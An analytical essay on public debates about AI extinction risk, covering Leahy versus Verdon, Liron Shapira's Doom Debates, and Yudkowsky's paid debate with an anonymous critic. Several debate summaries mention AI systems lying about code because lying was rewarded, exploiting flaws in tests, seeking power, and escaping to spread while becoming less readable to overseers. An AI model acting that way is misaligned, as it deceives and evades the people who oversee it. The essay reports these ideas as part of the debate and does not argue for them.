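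The defender answered this post almost line by line and concluded that everything Leahy had said was correct. The defender thought Leahy had spent hours looking for cruxes while Verdon was evasive and mostly incoherent, but admitted to knowing Leahy's arguments beforehand and possibly being biased as a result. Readers seemed to side with the defender. The post's writer found this disappointing but not surprising, because the forum already agreed with Leahy, and argued that a performance that pleases the forum may persuade nobody else.

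Another commenter accepted that Leahy had the better arguments but still thought Verdon had won. This commenter focused on how the exchange would look to technically skilled people on the edge of Verdon's following, which the other two had mostly ignored. The commenter thought Verdon controlled the social tone throughout and Leahy failed to establish that both were there to reason together. Leahy's defender replied that such viewers already liked Verdon and would be hard to persuade, and that Verdon had not won over any rationalists either.

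These three viewers, out of many thousands, all posted on one forum and were willing to write at length about a three-hour recording. Their reactions show that the same exchange can look like patient questioning to one person and bullying to another. They also divided according to what they had believed beforehand, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that debate exposes weak reasoning to everyone equally.

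Still, the debate exposed some weak points on both sides. Verdon conceded that some technologies might need a ban, that growth was not his only final value, and that institutions would eventually need to act. Mowshowitz thought Verdon had asked Leahy excellent questions, many of which had no good answers, and the LessWrong writer noticed how little of Leahy's case concerned AI. But it took careful viewers to collect these points, and most people do not watch a three-hour video that closely.

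### Verdon on stage and on X

Mowshowitz made the most detailed record of the debate, with time stamps, and came away liking the Verdon who took part. He described three versions of Verdon. The first accepted that his positions had downsides and was willing to discuss trade-offs. Mowshowitz found this version's view of the world close to Leahy's and his own, and could imagine working with him. The second was civil but would defend a modest claim, switch to a much stronger one, and return to the modest one when Leahy objected, sometimes saying that this was all e/acc had ever asked for. Both debaters called this "bait and switch". The third was Verdon's account on X, which Mowshowitz described as lying and trolling, and this version did not appear in the debate.

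Both men said afterwards that it had been a good discussion. They also sat for a joint interview, which Machine Learning Street Talk later included in *Connor Leahy*, an episode filmed around the debate. Verdon then invited Yudkowsky to debate him, which Mowshowitz welcomed. But Verdon also accused Leahy of grandstanding, though most of the debate's first two hours had been about Verdon's positions. He then went back to posting a stream of memes and attacks.

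This does not show which version of Verdon is sincere, and Mowshowitz did not claim to know. The setting alone explains much of the difference. On stage, Verdon faced one person who could ask follow-up questions, while on X he was posting to followers who enjoyed the insults and might never see an opponent's correction. The long conversation seems to have restrained him while it lasted, but it did not change how he behaved the following week.

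Mowshowitz was already a critic who knew the account well, and the debate still improved his view of Verdon, which bears on the worry that debates legitimize accelerationists. A newcomer who met e/acc only through the debate would think it more careful and courteous than its posts. An advocate could guard against this by reading posts aloud on stage and asking Verdon whether he stood by them, which would also make it harder for him to switch between versions of his position. Verdon's concessions are on video, so anyone can quote them when the account makes a stronger claim.

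Mowshowitz was glad to have studied the debate once but saw "no need to ever do it again". He had learned what the best version of Verdon believed, and the posts that followed gave him no reason to expect anything new from a second analysis.

### The remark about force

One passage became much more widely known than the arguments around it. Leahy was explaining that societies limit competition because people agree not to attack one another, and the state keeps the right to use force against anyone who breaks the agreement. Mowshowitz described this as the ordinary idea of a social contract, which lets people settle disputes with words instead of bullets. But Leahy used a violent example that a listener could connect with Verdon. His defender on LessWrong referred to a "headshot comment" and thought it could sound like a veiled threat.

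At the time, Verdon pointed out that the remark was a mistake and showed no real alarm. Afterwards he claimed on X that Leahy had called for violence, and labelled his opponents future terrorists. The short clip made that claim easier to believe because it left out the surrounding discussion of law and competition, which explained the remark. Mowshowitz urged his readers to look at the context, and concluded that Leahy had neither threatened anyone nor encouraged violence.

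He still thought Leahy had made a tactical error, because the point did not need the example, which was bound to cause more anger than understanding. Leahy's defender, who excused nearly everything else, said the comment was embarrassing and rude, though not meant as a threat. Both were among Leahy's most sympathetic viewers, and they agreed with Verdon's first reaction. The LessWrong writer who harshly criticised Leahy did not mention the remark. Someone who watched the whole debate could object to how Leahy argued and hardly notice the line that caused him the most trouble on X.

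Some people will therefore see only the worst ten seconds of an advocate's debate, without the qualifications. The charge that safety advocates encourage violence came up again around Yudkowsky's paid debate in May 2026, so advocates can expect opponents to look for lines that could support it.

This debate only partly fits the usual claim that debates reward aggressive performers. Leahy was more aggressive on stage, which lost him the respect of the listener he most needed to persuade, while Verdon did better by being calm and vague. Aggression was more useful after the debate on X, where Verdon could attack with no one present to answer. A narrow motion and a moderator who insisted on answers would have helped with the vagueness, but not with the attacks on X.

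### Advice for the next speaker

The boldest of several proposals from readers of these accounts was that Leahy should stop debating until someone better suited could take over. The commenter who thought Verdon had won suggested Yoshua Bengio, arguing that an experienced professor knows how to keep a conversation focused on reasons. Another reader did not think Verdon was worthy of debating Bengio, which is a form of the legitimation argument. The first then suggested that Bengio debate Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher who is sceptical of some common arguments for catastrophe, probably in writing. That might well produce a better discussion, but it would do nothing about Verdon's followers, who were the original reason for concern.

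The same commenter suggested, more practically, that Leahy rehearse against friends who imitate Verdon's evasions. A stand-in's drawbacks matter less in rehearsal, where the speaker is learning to recognise a change of subject and explain it to viewers in a sentence or two.

Others wanted the movement to send only calm, polished speakers. One cited the film *Don't Look Up*, in which a scientist loses her temper on television while warning about a comet. Another reader correctly objected that a film is not evidence of how real audiences behave. One member disliked Leahy's confrontational public persona and argued that friendly manners are useful to anyone who needs other people's help. Politeness made little difference to persuasion in the research on social media, but this debate suggests that it helps speakers keep the trust they need to be heard again. The LessWrong writer's opinion of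 AI risk did not change, but the writer lost confidence in Leahy.

The first proposal about X was to stay off it. Its author thought the platform produces badly reasoned, emotional replies that opponents can later use to discredit better arguments, and that people would find it hard not to answer the Jezos account. Leahy's case shows the limits of this advice, because he made the damaging remark on a podcast and other people brought it to X. Staying off the platform would have spared him the quarrel, but somebody would still have had to post the context.

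A forum member feared that a culture war between the safety and e/acc camps would damage the community's own thinking and, later, AI policy. The member wanted people to keep engaging, but thought that anyone who would correct a bad argument aimed at their own side should also correct the same kind of argument aimed at the other side, whoever makes it. The member thought the behaviour of the community's best-known people would matter most. The rule takes little effort to follow and is easy to check. Mowshowitz was following it when he told readers who agreed with him that Leahy's remark had been a mistake. Following it would also mean acknowledging when Verdon says something modest and true.

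Some readers doubted that debates were worth having. One thought reading people's work was a better way to form an opinion, and that using debates to persuade others made the public conversation more hostile. The commenter who had proposed Bengio replied that the conversation was already hostile, so advocates had to learn to argue honestly within it. The LessWrong writer sketched how the debate should have gone. Verdon would explain why he wants to speed up, Leahy would explain why he thinks AI built too early would kill everyone, Verdon would give his reasons for thinking the risk is low, and Leahy would answer each of them. They would continue until they found exactly where they disagreed. The writer estimated that only five to ten minutes of the three-hour debate went this way.

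## Liron Shapira's debates with accelerationists, 2023 to 2026

Liron Shapira has published a debate, an interview or a reply to another person's argument nearly every week since mid-2024, usually involving people who think he exaggerates the danger from AI. If frequent public debate changes minds, his record is a good place to look for evidence.

### Four hours on X

In September 2023, a few weeks after Hotz debated Yudkowsky, Shapira accepted an invitation to an X Space, a live audio room, where he argued alone against Verdon, Bayeslord and other e/acc supporters. He published the nearly four-hour recording on 30 December 2025 as *I Debated Beff Jezos and His "e/acc" Army*.

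His chapter list divides the argument into 19 subjects, averaging about 12 minutes each. For the first hour he debated other members of the group about foom, the point at which a tool becomes an agent, and mathematical objections involving ergodicity. Then Bayeslord joined, and nine minutes later Verdon came in and contrasted prior knowledge of physics with data from the internet. After that they discussed chaos theory, the limits of computer hardware, a 10-megabyte AI virus, nuclear weapons and the Roman Empire. Only after three hours did they get to the difficulty of switching off a powerful AI, which is central to the argument for extinction risk.

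Arguing alone against a group is harder because each newcomer can raise a fresh objection while the lone speaker has to remember all the old ones. Critics of creationism complained about single opponents who piled up objections this way, and a group can do it without anyone intending to. But nobody in the group Shapira debated had to defend all of e/acc, and Bayeslord did not have to answer for an objection that someone else had raised an hour earlier. Shapira's was the only position a listener could follow from beginning to end, which may have helped him with those who stayed.

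The group also discussed a 5 per cent probability of doom by GPT-5. OpenAI had released GPT-5 by the time Shapira published the recording, and doom had not occurred. This is very weak evidence against the forecast, which implied a 95 per cent chance of survival.

In his notes to the episode, Shapira calls the Space one of the experiences that made him realise that debating AI doom was his calling, and the only time Verdon had "ever not been too chicken to debate me". The release was partly a dare. Creationists made much the same charge against Dawkins, and it is no better as evidence here. Verdon debated Leahy for three hours a few months after the Space, so he was willing to debate another safety advocate.

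The notes also say that e/acc supporters think AI takeover is unlikely because it would be an "illegal exception" to the rule that accelerating technology is always best. Few e/acc supporters would recognise this as their reasoning. Verdon has argued from market selection and the limits of forecasting, but the notes cover neither argument.

Six months earlier, Nathan Labenz, host of the AI podcast The Cognitive Revolution, had put the case for safety to the same two founders in a calmer setting. In Moment of Zen's *Effective Accelerationism and the AI Safety Debate* (2023), he joined Erik Torenberg and Dan Romero to question Verdon and Bayeslord, both still anonymous. The founders explained e/acc for most of the first hour. The pushback began after 56 minutes, followed by a chapter of about 18 minutes on the case for AI safety. The rest of the episode covered e/acc's replies, including the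 hidden costs of dwelling on dangers and whether people would botch AI as they had nuclear power.

That order is much easier for a newcomer to follow, because they learn what e/acc believes before hearing what is wrong with it. It also gives e/acc nearly an hour to make a good impression, so the podcast is a bigger concern than the X Space for anyone worried about legitimizing e/acc. Neither event had a vote, so nobody can say which persuaded more listeners.

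### Stops on the Doom Train

Shapira started Doom Debates in mid-2024 because he was tired of podcasts on which people such as Andreessen dismissed the danger of AI and the host agreed. In *Why I Started Doom Debates*, a talk to people who make videos about AI safety, Shapira (2026) says he wants to make more people aware that AI may soon kill everyone and to improve the quality of debate about it. He would count the show as a success when influential people could no longer ignore an invitation to defend their views.

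His main method is what he calls the Doom Train. He breaks the argument for doom into claims, which he calls stops, and asks each guest where they would get off. In *Rationalist Podcasts Unite!*, Shapira explained the stops to Eneasz Brodski and Steven Zuber, who host a podcast on rationality called The Bayesian Conspiracy. The main ones are roughly these:

1. Superintelligence is coming soon. The economist Robin Hanson gets off here, because he can easily imagine another century without it.
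2. A mind could be far more capable than the cleverest human.
3. A very intelligent AI could have goals that people would find terrible. This is the orthogonality thesis, which Hotz accepted.
4. Such an AI would seek power, whatever its goals.
5. People will not learn to align AI in time. LeCun gets off here, since he expects engineers to manage it.

The method quickly shows where a guest disagrees, which Leahy spent two hours trying to find out from Verdon. Its weakness is that it encourages guests to treat partial doubt about one stop as a reason to get off the train. If a guest gives one stop a 50 per cent chance of being true and each of the other four 90 per cent, given the stops before it, their probability for the whole chain is still about 33 per cent. Shapira's own estimate of doom is about 50 per cent. If it rested only on these five stops, he would have to give each of them about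 87 per cent on average, which leaves some doubt at every stop.

Brodski said he felt "a little bit of train fatigue" and would rather hear a guest's one or two biggest objections than go through every stop each time. Shapira agreed that this was a good point and considered finding out a guest's main objections beforehand.

Shapira prepares heavily for some guests. Before debating Hanson, he read most of what Hanson had written on the subject and practiced by arguing Hanson's side against another opponent. He says that more than half of what he says in a debate is restating the other person's view and asking what it implies. By his account, this can take almost all of the two hours, leaving him a few minutes to say why he disagrees. This is fairer to guests than most debating, but listeners who came to hear the guest refuted may be disappointed.

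### The guests who don't change their minds

In mid-2025, Shapira told Brodski and Zuber that his guests' estimates of the probability of doom usually did not change. His "greatest victory" was an unnamed guest who raised their estimate by 5 percentage points. He blames habits people learn from punditry and school debating, where speakers score points and protect their egos. He would like guests to name a crux and let him attack it, but most keep shifting their arguments, so he never finds out what would change their minds.

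Brodski does not expect anybody to change their mind in one conversation. He had been religious, and it took him months of returning to the arguments to become an atheist. If he is right, counting changed minds at the end of an episode will miss most of a debate's effect. The economist Noah Smith may be an example of a delayed change. He returned to the show in March 2026 to explain why his probability of doom had risen tenfold (Shapira, 2026), which means it started at 10 per cent or below. But AI had also advanced in the meantime, and the listing does not link the change to the earlier debate.

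The clearest change of mind Shapira describes in detail is his own. He used to dismiss worries about unemployment, but a conversation with the AI researcher David Duvenaud persuaded him that people could gradually lose their economic power even without foom (rapid, runaway AI self-improvement). He describes the conversation as more of an interview than a debate.

Shapira says he makes the show for viewers rather than guests. After an episode, each debater's followers usually tell him that he won. Shapira compares this to a hologram toy that shows each person the picture they expect. But he believes there is a "hidden audience of independents" whose views shift slightly with every episode. The case for debate depends on this uncommitted audience, and he offered no evidence of its size.

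### Would it be good for AI to replace us?

Most Doom Debates guests are not accelerationists. Many are academics, bloggers or people who share Shapira's worries. He has also moderated debates between others, including Max Tegmark against the policy writer Dean Ball, and hosted Yudkowsky's paid debate. In May 2026, the month of Yudkowsky's debate, he talked to two people who want AI to arrive sooner. One was Ben Goertzel, a veteran AI researcher who wants to build it "even FASTER", according to his episode's title in Doom Debates (2026). The other posts as @lumpenspace and had about 22,000 followers on X.

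In *Debate with @lumpenspace (AI Accelerationist)*, Shapira began by asking whether his guest was on "Team Beff Jezos". Lumpenspace said that he was on "Team Intelligence", and that he cared little about thermodynamics and a lot about intelligence and evolution. Doom Debates released the hour-long episode on 7 May. They had recorded it in the weeks after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, an attack both condemned.

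They then compared their probabilities of doom. Lumpenspace put the chance that nothing of value would exist at close to zero, but he saw around a 30 per cent chance that biological humans would be gone within about two generations. He preferred to say that they would be "superseded". Shapira put the chance of everyone being dead by 2050 at about 50 per cent. Their forecasts for the human species were therefore closer than their positions suggest, and they disagreed mainly about whether its replacement would be bad.

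Lumpenspace argued that intelligence and goals have grown together over the history of life. A person has more varied goals than a cat, can revise them, and wants to become more intelligent. He expected a superintelligence to continue this pattern and value things humans could not understand. He said a modern city would have terrified an early ape-man, and he was glad such creatures had not managed to align us with their values.

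Shapira calls himself a transhumanist and could accept successors without human bodies if they carried on enough of what people care about. He distinguished changes in morality from a complete break with it. He guessed that if someone fully described modern life to everyone who has ever lived, at least a fifth would approve of it on the whole, despite hating parts of it. Lumpenspace thought most would be horrified, and added that the gap between humans and a superintelligence would be far larger than the gap between ancient and modern people.

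The discussion then turned to paperclips, the standard example of a worthless goal. Lumpenspace said no superintelligence would fill the universe with them because that would be boring. Shapira asked him to imagine a program that plans towards whatever goal its maker sets, and asked where the boredom would come from if nobody had programmed it in. Lumpenspace answered that no such program would be superhuman, since it would need godlike means and insect-like ends, and nothing in evolution had combined the two.

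Lumpenspace's argument generalises from animals that share a long evolutionary history, which AI systems do not. Shapira offered human counterexamples, including a celebrated and highly intelligent chef who devotes himself to sushi. Lumpenspace replied that he could not imagine John von Neumann, one of the great mathematicians of the last century, aiming to be the best in the world at sudoku. Neither example settles what an AI system would want.

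Lumpenspace's better argument was that AIs which put everything into becoming more intelligent would outcompete those that pursued anything else. Shapira expected the winners to be those that put everything into survival and replication. But even if lumpenspace is right, an AI can seek intelligence as a means to another goal, such as getting more paperclips. Competition would then select for ability without making the AI's final goal any more interesting.

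They also argued about nanobots that kill everyone at once without warning. Lumpenspace thought this physically impossible, because the attacker would need to track billions of people in a chaotic world, and even a sensor every metre would allow only a month of weather forecasts. Shapira replied that a superintelligence might push the weather into a more predictable state instead of forecasting it. Shapira listed the powers of a superintelligence and orthogonality as their two cruxes, but orthogonality comes much closer to being one. Lumpenspace said that an AI able to "eat a planet" would certainly appear, so the outcome of the nanobot argument would not have changed his conclusion.

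This hour probably did more for an uncommitted listener than Leahy's three hours with Verdon. An accelerationist gave a 30 per cent chance that humans would be gone within two generations and, when asked when, said, "I have no idea. I hope not too late." Anyone who wants humans to survive can judge that without studying the physics. The guest deserves some credit for answering directly. Shapira opened by saying that he expected a face-to-face talk to be more civil than their exchanges on X, and it was. Appearing on the show may have given a fairly obscure account some standing, but the admission seems unlikely to attract many recruits.

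### Voting with flags

On 6 June 2026, Shapira debated several challengers at LessOnline, a conference in Berkeley for readers of LessWrong and similar blogs. Shapira (2026) borrowed the format from *Surrounded*, a series by the video company Jubilee in which one person argues with a circle of opponents. He defended three claims for 15 minutes each: that godlike AI is coming soon, that people will not align the first superintelligences, and that the outcome would be lethal even if they did. When half the audience raised flags, the producer called the next challenger.

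The first five challengers got between two and five minutes each. One argued that training such an AI might need more power than the Earth can supply. Shapira pointed out that a brain runs on 20 watts, and it emerged that the two disagreed only about whether 2032 counts as soon. Another suggested that warnings like Shapira's would make researchers more careful and so slow AI down. Shapira answered that "humanity is generally insane". A third doubted that it would happen within ten years but was unsure about twenty. Shapira had by then said that even 2050 would be "pretty soon", which made his first claim harder to refute.

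The best exchange was on the second claim. A challenger named Ishan argued that a new AI model starts blank, with no inclination to kill people or to save them, so we have no reason to assume that training only hides a hostile goal. When a model lies about its code, he said, its makers have accidentally rewarded lying. Shapira compared AI to a student who gets an A by exploiting flaws in the test, and then to life, which spread over the Earth because anything that copies itself well tends to spread. He expected some AI programs to do the same. Ishan asked for evidence, and the flags went up as Shapira started to answer.

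The next challenger, Slava, said future AI would probably consist of teams of agents whose messages people could read and check. Shapira accepted that this might be true of an organisation designed that way, but worried about a program that escaped and had a strong incentive to become less readable as it spread.

The flags prevented speakers from avoiding a question for 20 minutes, which had been a problem in the Leahy debate, but they also cut off answers that needed more than a few minutes. They did not show who was winning, because a raised flag could mean that the challenger was weak, that the subject had become dull or, as Shapira told the room, that people disliked his answer. The organisers could have asked the audience to vote on each claim before and after it was debated.

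The challengers who spoke on the first two claims mostly questioned how likely doom is rather than arguing for faster AI development, so the event is weak evidence of how accelerationists would fare in this format. It led Peter Clarke, a challenger who argued that a superintelligence would value life, to interview Shapira on his own podcast. Shapira republished the episode as *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*.

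### Who watches and who pays

Shapira put the show's audience at 30,000 hours of viewing a month in mid-2025, doubling about every three months. At that rate, it would have reached about 170,000 hours a month by February 2026. In his talk that month, Shapira reported about 2,000 hours per video, with one or two videos a week, or roughly 9,000 to 17,000 hours a month from new episodes. Old episodes and audio listeners would add to that, but growth had almost certainly been slower than he hoped. The transcript of the talk also gives the show 150,000 YouTube subscribers, which is hard to reconcile with his other figures, so viewing time is the safer guide.

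If 3,000 people watched the Munk Debate for an hour and a half, that would be 4,500 viewing hours, more than twice the figure for a typical episode of Shapira's show, though he has the advantage of doing one every week.

Shapira's viewers were 96 per cent male, and 80 per cent lived in the United States, Britain or Canada. He described them as passionate and said they were relieved that somebody was answering the bad arguments they heard elsewhere. They sound like an audience that already agrees with him. He also said that posts on X had persuaded people more easily when ChatGPT was new, before users there settled into their positions.

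The same committed viewers fund the show. Shapira worked unpaid for the first year, until a viewer donated one bitcoin. He then hired a full-time producer and built a studio. Twenty-five viewers donated in the first six months after he started asking for money, while advertising brought in only $400 a month. Donors of $1,000 or more become "mission partners", who see episodes early and help shape the show. Donations let him do without advertisers, but they also give him a reason to please people who are already convinced.

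The best evidence that Shapira reaches people beyond his usual audience comes from guests who bring their own followers. His most popular episode as of mid-2025 was with Mike Israetel, a bodybuilder with a large YouTube following. After Shapira debated the streamer Destiny, some of Destiny's fans asked for a turn, and Shapira gave them an episode in February 2026. Their willingness to argue with him suggests that they did not yet agree. An advocate who wants to reach undecided listeners should therefore care at least as much about who follows the guest as about what the guest believes.

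But such guests are hard to get. Only about one in ten people Shapira invites accepts, and neither Altman nor Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied. He answers many prominent optimists by playing a recording and responding to it in an episode, which works much like a written rebuttal.

### The critics and the missing measurement

Brodski worried mainly about how the message affects people who believe it. He had seen some fall into serious depression, and when Shapira asked whether he would make 95 per cent of the world believe that doom was very likely, he said he might not. Shapira answered that the first people to join a community about doom are often those already drawn to despair, and that a wider audience would cope better. Shapira calls his own work fearmongering and thinks people are not nearly afraid enough.

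Shapira also drew criticism for comparing his debating to "camping" in a shooting game, in which a player stays in one spot and shoots whoever comes past. Zuber replied that this was not a "scout mindset", the writer Julia Galef's term for wanting to see the truth whichever side it favours. Shapira said he tried to keep one anyway. His change of view after talking to Duvenaud supports this claim, but a host who has heard each objection dozens of times will find it hard to consider one afresh.

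In *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025) compared the cost-effectiveness of YouTube channels. They multiplied minutes watched by scores for the importance of the audience, how well the video conveyed its message, and how closely that message matched the one a donor wanted to spread, then divided by cost. Channels that earned their own money and videos of 5 to 30 minutes did best, ahead of long podcasts. Abramovitch said in the comments that counting creators' unpaid time had affected Doom Debates "quite severely".

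Shapira said he would need 25 times as many views for advertising to cover production, which implies that production costs about $10,000 a month. At one or two videos a week, that buys roughly 50 to 100 minutes of viewing per dollar, not counting his time. Abramovitch and Chen calculated that paying people the world's average wage to watch would buy 10 minutes per dollar, and that good channels achieve 150 to 300 after adjusting for quality. Doom Debates is probably a reasonable way to buy attention, though not an outstanding one.

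Replying to Abramovitch and Chen, Percy pointed out that YouTube has no data on whether viewers changed their beliefs, so the method measures cost and watch time rather than persuasion. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* objects that viewing time is the wrong measure if the goal is to get people to act.

Shapira could measure persuasion with little extra work. He already asks every guest for a probability of doom, and he could ask viewers for theirs before and after an episode. If a typical viewer's answer changes by about 10 points either way for no particular reason, he would need roughly 800 people to answer twice to detect an average shift of one point. One episode might not attract that many replies, but a few months of episodes could. He could also ask viewers how sure they were at the start, to find out how many of the independents he hopes to reach are watching.

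## Eliezer Yudkowsky's paid debate with an anonymous opponent, May 2026

In the first week of May 2026, Yudkowsky debated an opponent who had put up $10,000 for the debate. The opponent posted on X as @47fucb4r8c69323, which the host, Shapira, shortened to 47F. 47F said that he directed an AI laboratory, but the claim is hard to check because he did not give his name.

### What the money was for

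Shapira (2026), in *Who Paid $10,000 to Debate Yudkowsky?*, explained the terms on a live stream on 1 May. 47F had already paid the $10,000 to Escrow.com, which holds a payment until the other side has done what it promised. Yudkowsky only had to turn up, not win or persuade anyone. 47F intended to keep his own camera off.

47F had earlier offered $5,000 to someone willing to debate him, and Shapira had volunteered. 47F was still considering Shapira when he got Yudkowsky instead. 47F had also spent weeks posting that Yudkowsky was backing out because he was chicken.

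Shapira did not think Yudkowsky wanted the money, since Yudkowsky's time is worth more than $10,000 an hour and some supporters of AI safety are billionaires. As Shapira understood it, Yudkowsky accepted because he thought a stranger should have some way to show that he really wanted a debate, and that $10,000 was a good threshold.

Charging a fee screens out idle challengers, but it selects for wealth and determination, and neither makes someone worth debating. In a reply to the announcement on X, Paul Crowley said he would want ten times as much to debate 47F. Yudkowsky could also have asked for a page explaining 47F's position. That would have cost 47F nothing, and Yudkowsky would have learned much more about the debate he was agreeing to.

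The fee weakens the worry that debating 47F gave him legitimacy. Levy argues that an invitation signals little about a speaker's merit once people know of an unflattering reason for it. The audience knew that 47F had paid to take part, so Yudkowsky's acceptance was poor evidence that 47F had anything worthwhile to say.

Shapira hosted the debate on his personal YouTube channel, which he pointed out "has nothing to do with the word doom", presumably to make the venue look more neutral. Critics called it a Doom Debates episode anyway. He decided against streaming it live, partly because Yudkowsky is careful about media appearances that people can twist. 47F predicted that Shapira would refuse to publish the recording, but Shapira published it within days.

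Shapira was less careful about his guest's anonymity. On the 1 May stream he and his producer gave Google's Gemini a screenshot of a $100 donation from 47F and asked it who the donor might be. From the phone network they guessed that he lived in Europe, probably London. Viewers objected, and Shapira promised to stop. The guessing was a joke, but 47F said during the debate that he feared for his safety, and a host who wants hostile guests to trust him should not joke about identifying them.

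### Accelerationist or critic

47F used mocking nicknames and insults, as e/acc's rougher accounts do, but he did not argue in the debate for building AI faster. His three main claims were that Yudkowsky's language could get AI researchers killed, that Yudkowsky does not understand language models, and that nobody can predict the future well enough to forecast extinction. An accelerationist could make all of these claims, but so could a researcher who was content with the current pace or favoured some regulation.

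It is therefore safer to call 47F a critic of AI safety advocates than an accelerationist. The debate is still relevant to whether advocates should debate accelerationists, because he was anonymous, abusive and fairly obscure, the kind of opponent people have in mind when they advise advocates to ignore e/acc.

### The forfeit and what followed

A LessWrong user transcribed the recording with speech-to-text software and asked Claude Opus 4.7, an AI model made by Anthropic, to check the facts. The idea came from 47F, who kept telling listeners to "ask your clanker", meaning their AI assistant. Claude's fact-check is detailed and often persuasive, but it is the work of one model using a machine-made transcript, and one of the claims it checked was about Anthropic. Claude's opinion that Yudkowsky won easily deserves about as much weight as one attentive viewer's.

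47F opened by saying, "I forfeit. I lose. The debate has concluded." About 50 minutes of accusation followed. He demanded that Yudkowsky disavow violence against AI researchers, and Yudkowsky did so at once and repeated it several times. 47F then said that Yudkowsky would still be morally to blame for any future attack. They also argued about whom Yudkowsky would authorise to kill 47F. Claude considered this argument a waste of time that made Yudkowsky look slightly absurd. 47F interrupted, shouted and swore. Yudkowsky interrupted too, and 47F used this against him. Shapira mostly just enforced turns.

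In the part of the exchange about AI, 47F argued that the future is unpredictable, and Yudkowsky answered with an analogy to a lottery. Nobody knows which of ten million tickets will win the only prize, so each holder can be 99.99999 per cent sure of losing. Yudkowsky thinks that a misaligned superintelligence could end up with any of a vast number of goals, and that very few of them would leave people alive. He therefore takes uncertainty about its goal as a reason to expect that people would not survive.

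This is a good answer to the claim that uncertainty rules out confident forecasts, but it assumes that an AI's goals are drawn at random, or nearly so. Developers train AI systems on human writing and reward behaviour that people approve of, so an opponent could say that this makes goals that are good for people more likely than a random draw would. The two sides could then argue about whether such training would still work on a far more capable system. According to Claude, 47F rarely argued for his claims and left listeners to ask an AI for the reasons.

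47F also said that researchers understand what happens inside large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Yudkowsky's test was whether anybody had extracted from a trained model an algorithm that explains why recent models are so much cleverer than older ones. Claude answered that nobody had yet. Yudkowsky had described the models as merely matrix multiplications, but he accepted 47F's minor technical correction that they contain other operations.

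Other claims went by too quickly for listeners to judge. For example, 47F said that critics had panned *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Claude found harsh reviews in The New York Times and The Atlantic, but also found that the book was a bestseller and appeared on The New Yorker's and The Guardian's lists of the best books of 2025. 47F also said that Nassim Taleb, who writes about risk, thinks Yudkowsky is an idiot. Claude could not find Taleb saying so.

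47F may never have wanted a debate. A reader who had heard the recording replied to defenderofthebasic's essay *yudkowsky is not a serious researcher*, which criticised Yudkowsky's conduct. According to the reader, 47F said he had arranged the payment so that he could restrict what Yudkowsky says about AI, on grounds of "trade libel and commercial disparagement", which are legal claims about false statements that harm somebody's business. As Shapira described the contract, Yudkowsky had agreed only to appear, so it is hard to see how accepting the money could limit what he says afterwards.

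Yudkowsky treated the fee as a sign that his opponent sincerely wanted to argue. If the reader is right, 47F was paying for something else, and the fee failed as a test of sincerity. A challenger with a legal or publicity motive may well be willing to pay more than one who is merely curious. Yudkowsky closed by saying that deals under capitalism are supposed to leave both parties better off, and that he did not think this had been the aim.

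### "Please Be Serious"

The debate prompted a LessWrong post, *Please Be Serious*, which asked Yudkowsky to stop appearing in public altogether. Its author believes that AI threatens human existence and credits Yudkowsky with much of the field's development. The author conceded that Yudkowsky probably came across as the sane one, but thought 47F made one critical point, that Yudkowsky may have been wrong to agree to the debate.

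According to the post, well-known people become choosier about whom they appear with because their reputation is valuable, and each undignified event uses some of it up. Yudkowsky wore a steampunk outfit with goggles and a hat to the debate. He has no high-school diploma to reassure a new audience, and the author does not think he is charismatic enough to make up for this. The author wanted him to keep writing and leave speaking to others, such as Soares.

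The argument about legitimation is about a gain for the opponent, whereas the author was worried about a loss to the advocate and, through him, to the movement. Because the audience knew about the $10,000 payment, 47F gained little respectability, but the payment also made Yudkowsky easier to mock as someone whose attention is for sale.

The author's main evidence that Yudkowsky does badly with the public was an older poll on r/samharris, a Reddit forum for followers of the writer and podcaster Sam Harris. It asked whether people should take Yudkowsky seriously, and 300 of 571 respondents (53 per cent) said no. One person replied that Yudkowsky was arguing for a surprising and alarming conclusion, so persuading about 45 per cent to take him seriously was an achievement. The author answered that the poll had not asked whether Yudkowsky was right, and that people can take somebody seriously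 without agreeing, as the author does with William Lane Craig, the Christian philosopher whom Dawkins refused to debate.

The author is right about the wording, but the poll is still weak evidence. Its respondents were self-selected and came from one forum. Even with a random sample of that size, the margin of error would be about four points, so a result of 53 per cent could not establish that a majority of the forum dismissed him. More importantly, nobody asked the same people about Soares or Bengio. If just as many would dismiss them, the problem is the message, and changing the messenger would not help. The poll also came before the debate, so it cannot show how the debate affected his reputation.

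Several readers disputed the description of Yudkowsky as a speaker. One guessed that he was in the top tenth of the population at public speaking and was willing to bet on a poll about it. That reader also thought that founding a well-known non-profit and writing a well-known book were far more selective credentials than a degree. The author also suggested a poll and a bet, but neither of them wanted to run the poll.

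Another reader, who said they were no fan of Yudkowsky, defended him by comparing him with Richard Stallman, the eccentric founder of the free software movement, who spoke for it alongside respectable intellectuals. The reader thought Yudkowsky's role was to attract unusual people whom a speaker in a suit would miss, and that those people had been exceptionally good at spreading his ideas. The author replied that AI safety needs the general public more than it needs steampunk enthusiasts.

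Both could be right about their own audience. Yudkowsky can only put off the people whom Soares or Bengio could reach if they see him, and in this case few did. One reader noted that the video had only 17,000 views at the time, about a twelfth of the figure Glasp gave for his debate with Hotz. The reader concluded that the event had little effect on public relations, though it may not have been worth Yudkowsky's time either. The author answered that anyone could later use the recording to present Yudkowsky as an unqualified grifter. This worry is reasonable, since Leahy's remark in 2024 spread on X without its context.

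*yudkowsky is not a serious researcher* shows how a critic could use the debate. It distinguishes scientists, who try to explain things to an audience, from politicians, who try to convince it of their authority, and calls Yudkowsky a politician. Some of its text is now blacked out. Several readers could not work out what he was supposed to have done wrong. The reader who reported 47F's legal plan had listened without the video, and thought that 47F had behaved more like a politician. That reader never saw the hat, so the reaction fits the view that the outfit was hurting Yudkowsky, though it is only one person's reaction. defenderofthebasic also credits Yudkowsky with convincing US senator Bernie Sanders, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that each of his appearances hurts the cause.

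The evidence in the post supports avoiding opponents who remain anonymous during the event, which is a narrower rule than the post's conclusion. One reader, who had not seen the debate and did not think the outfit hurt Yudkowsky's credibility, agreed that this is probably wise. An anonymous debater can shout without risking their reputation, while their opponent has a great deal to lose. This rule would have excluded 47F but allowed the debate with Hotz, which several viewers found useful.

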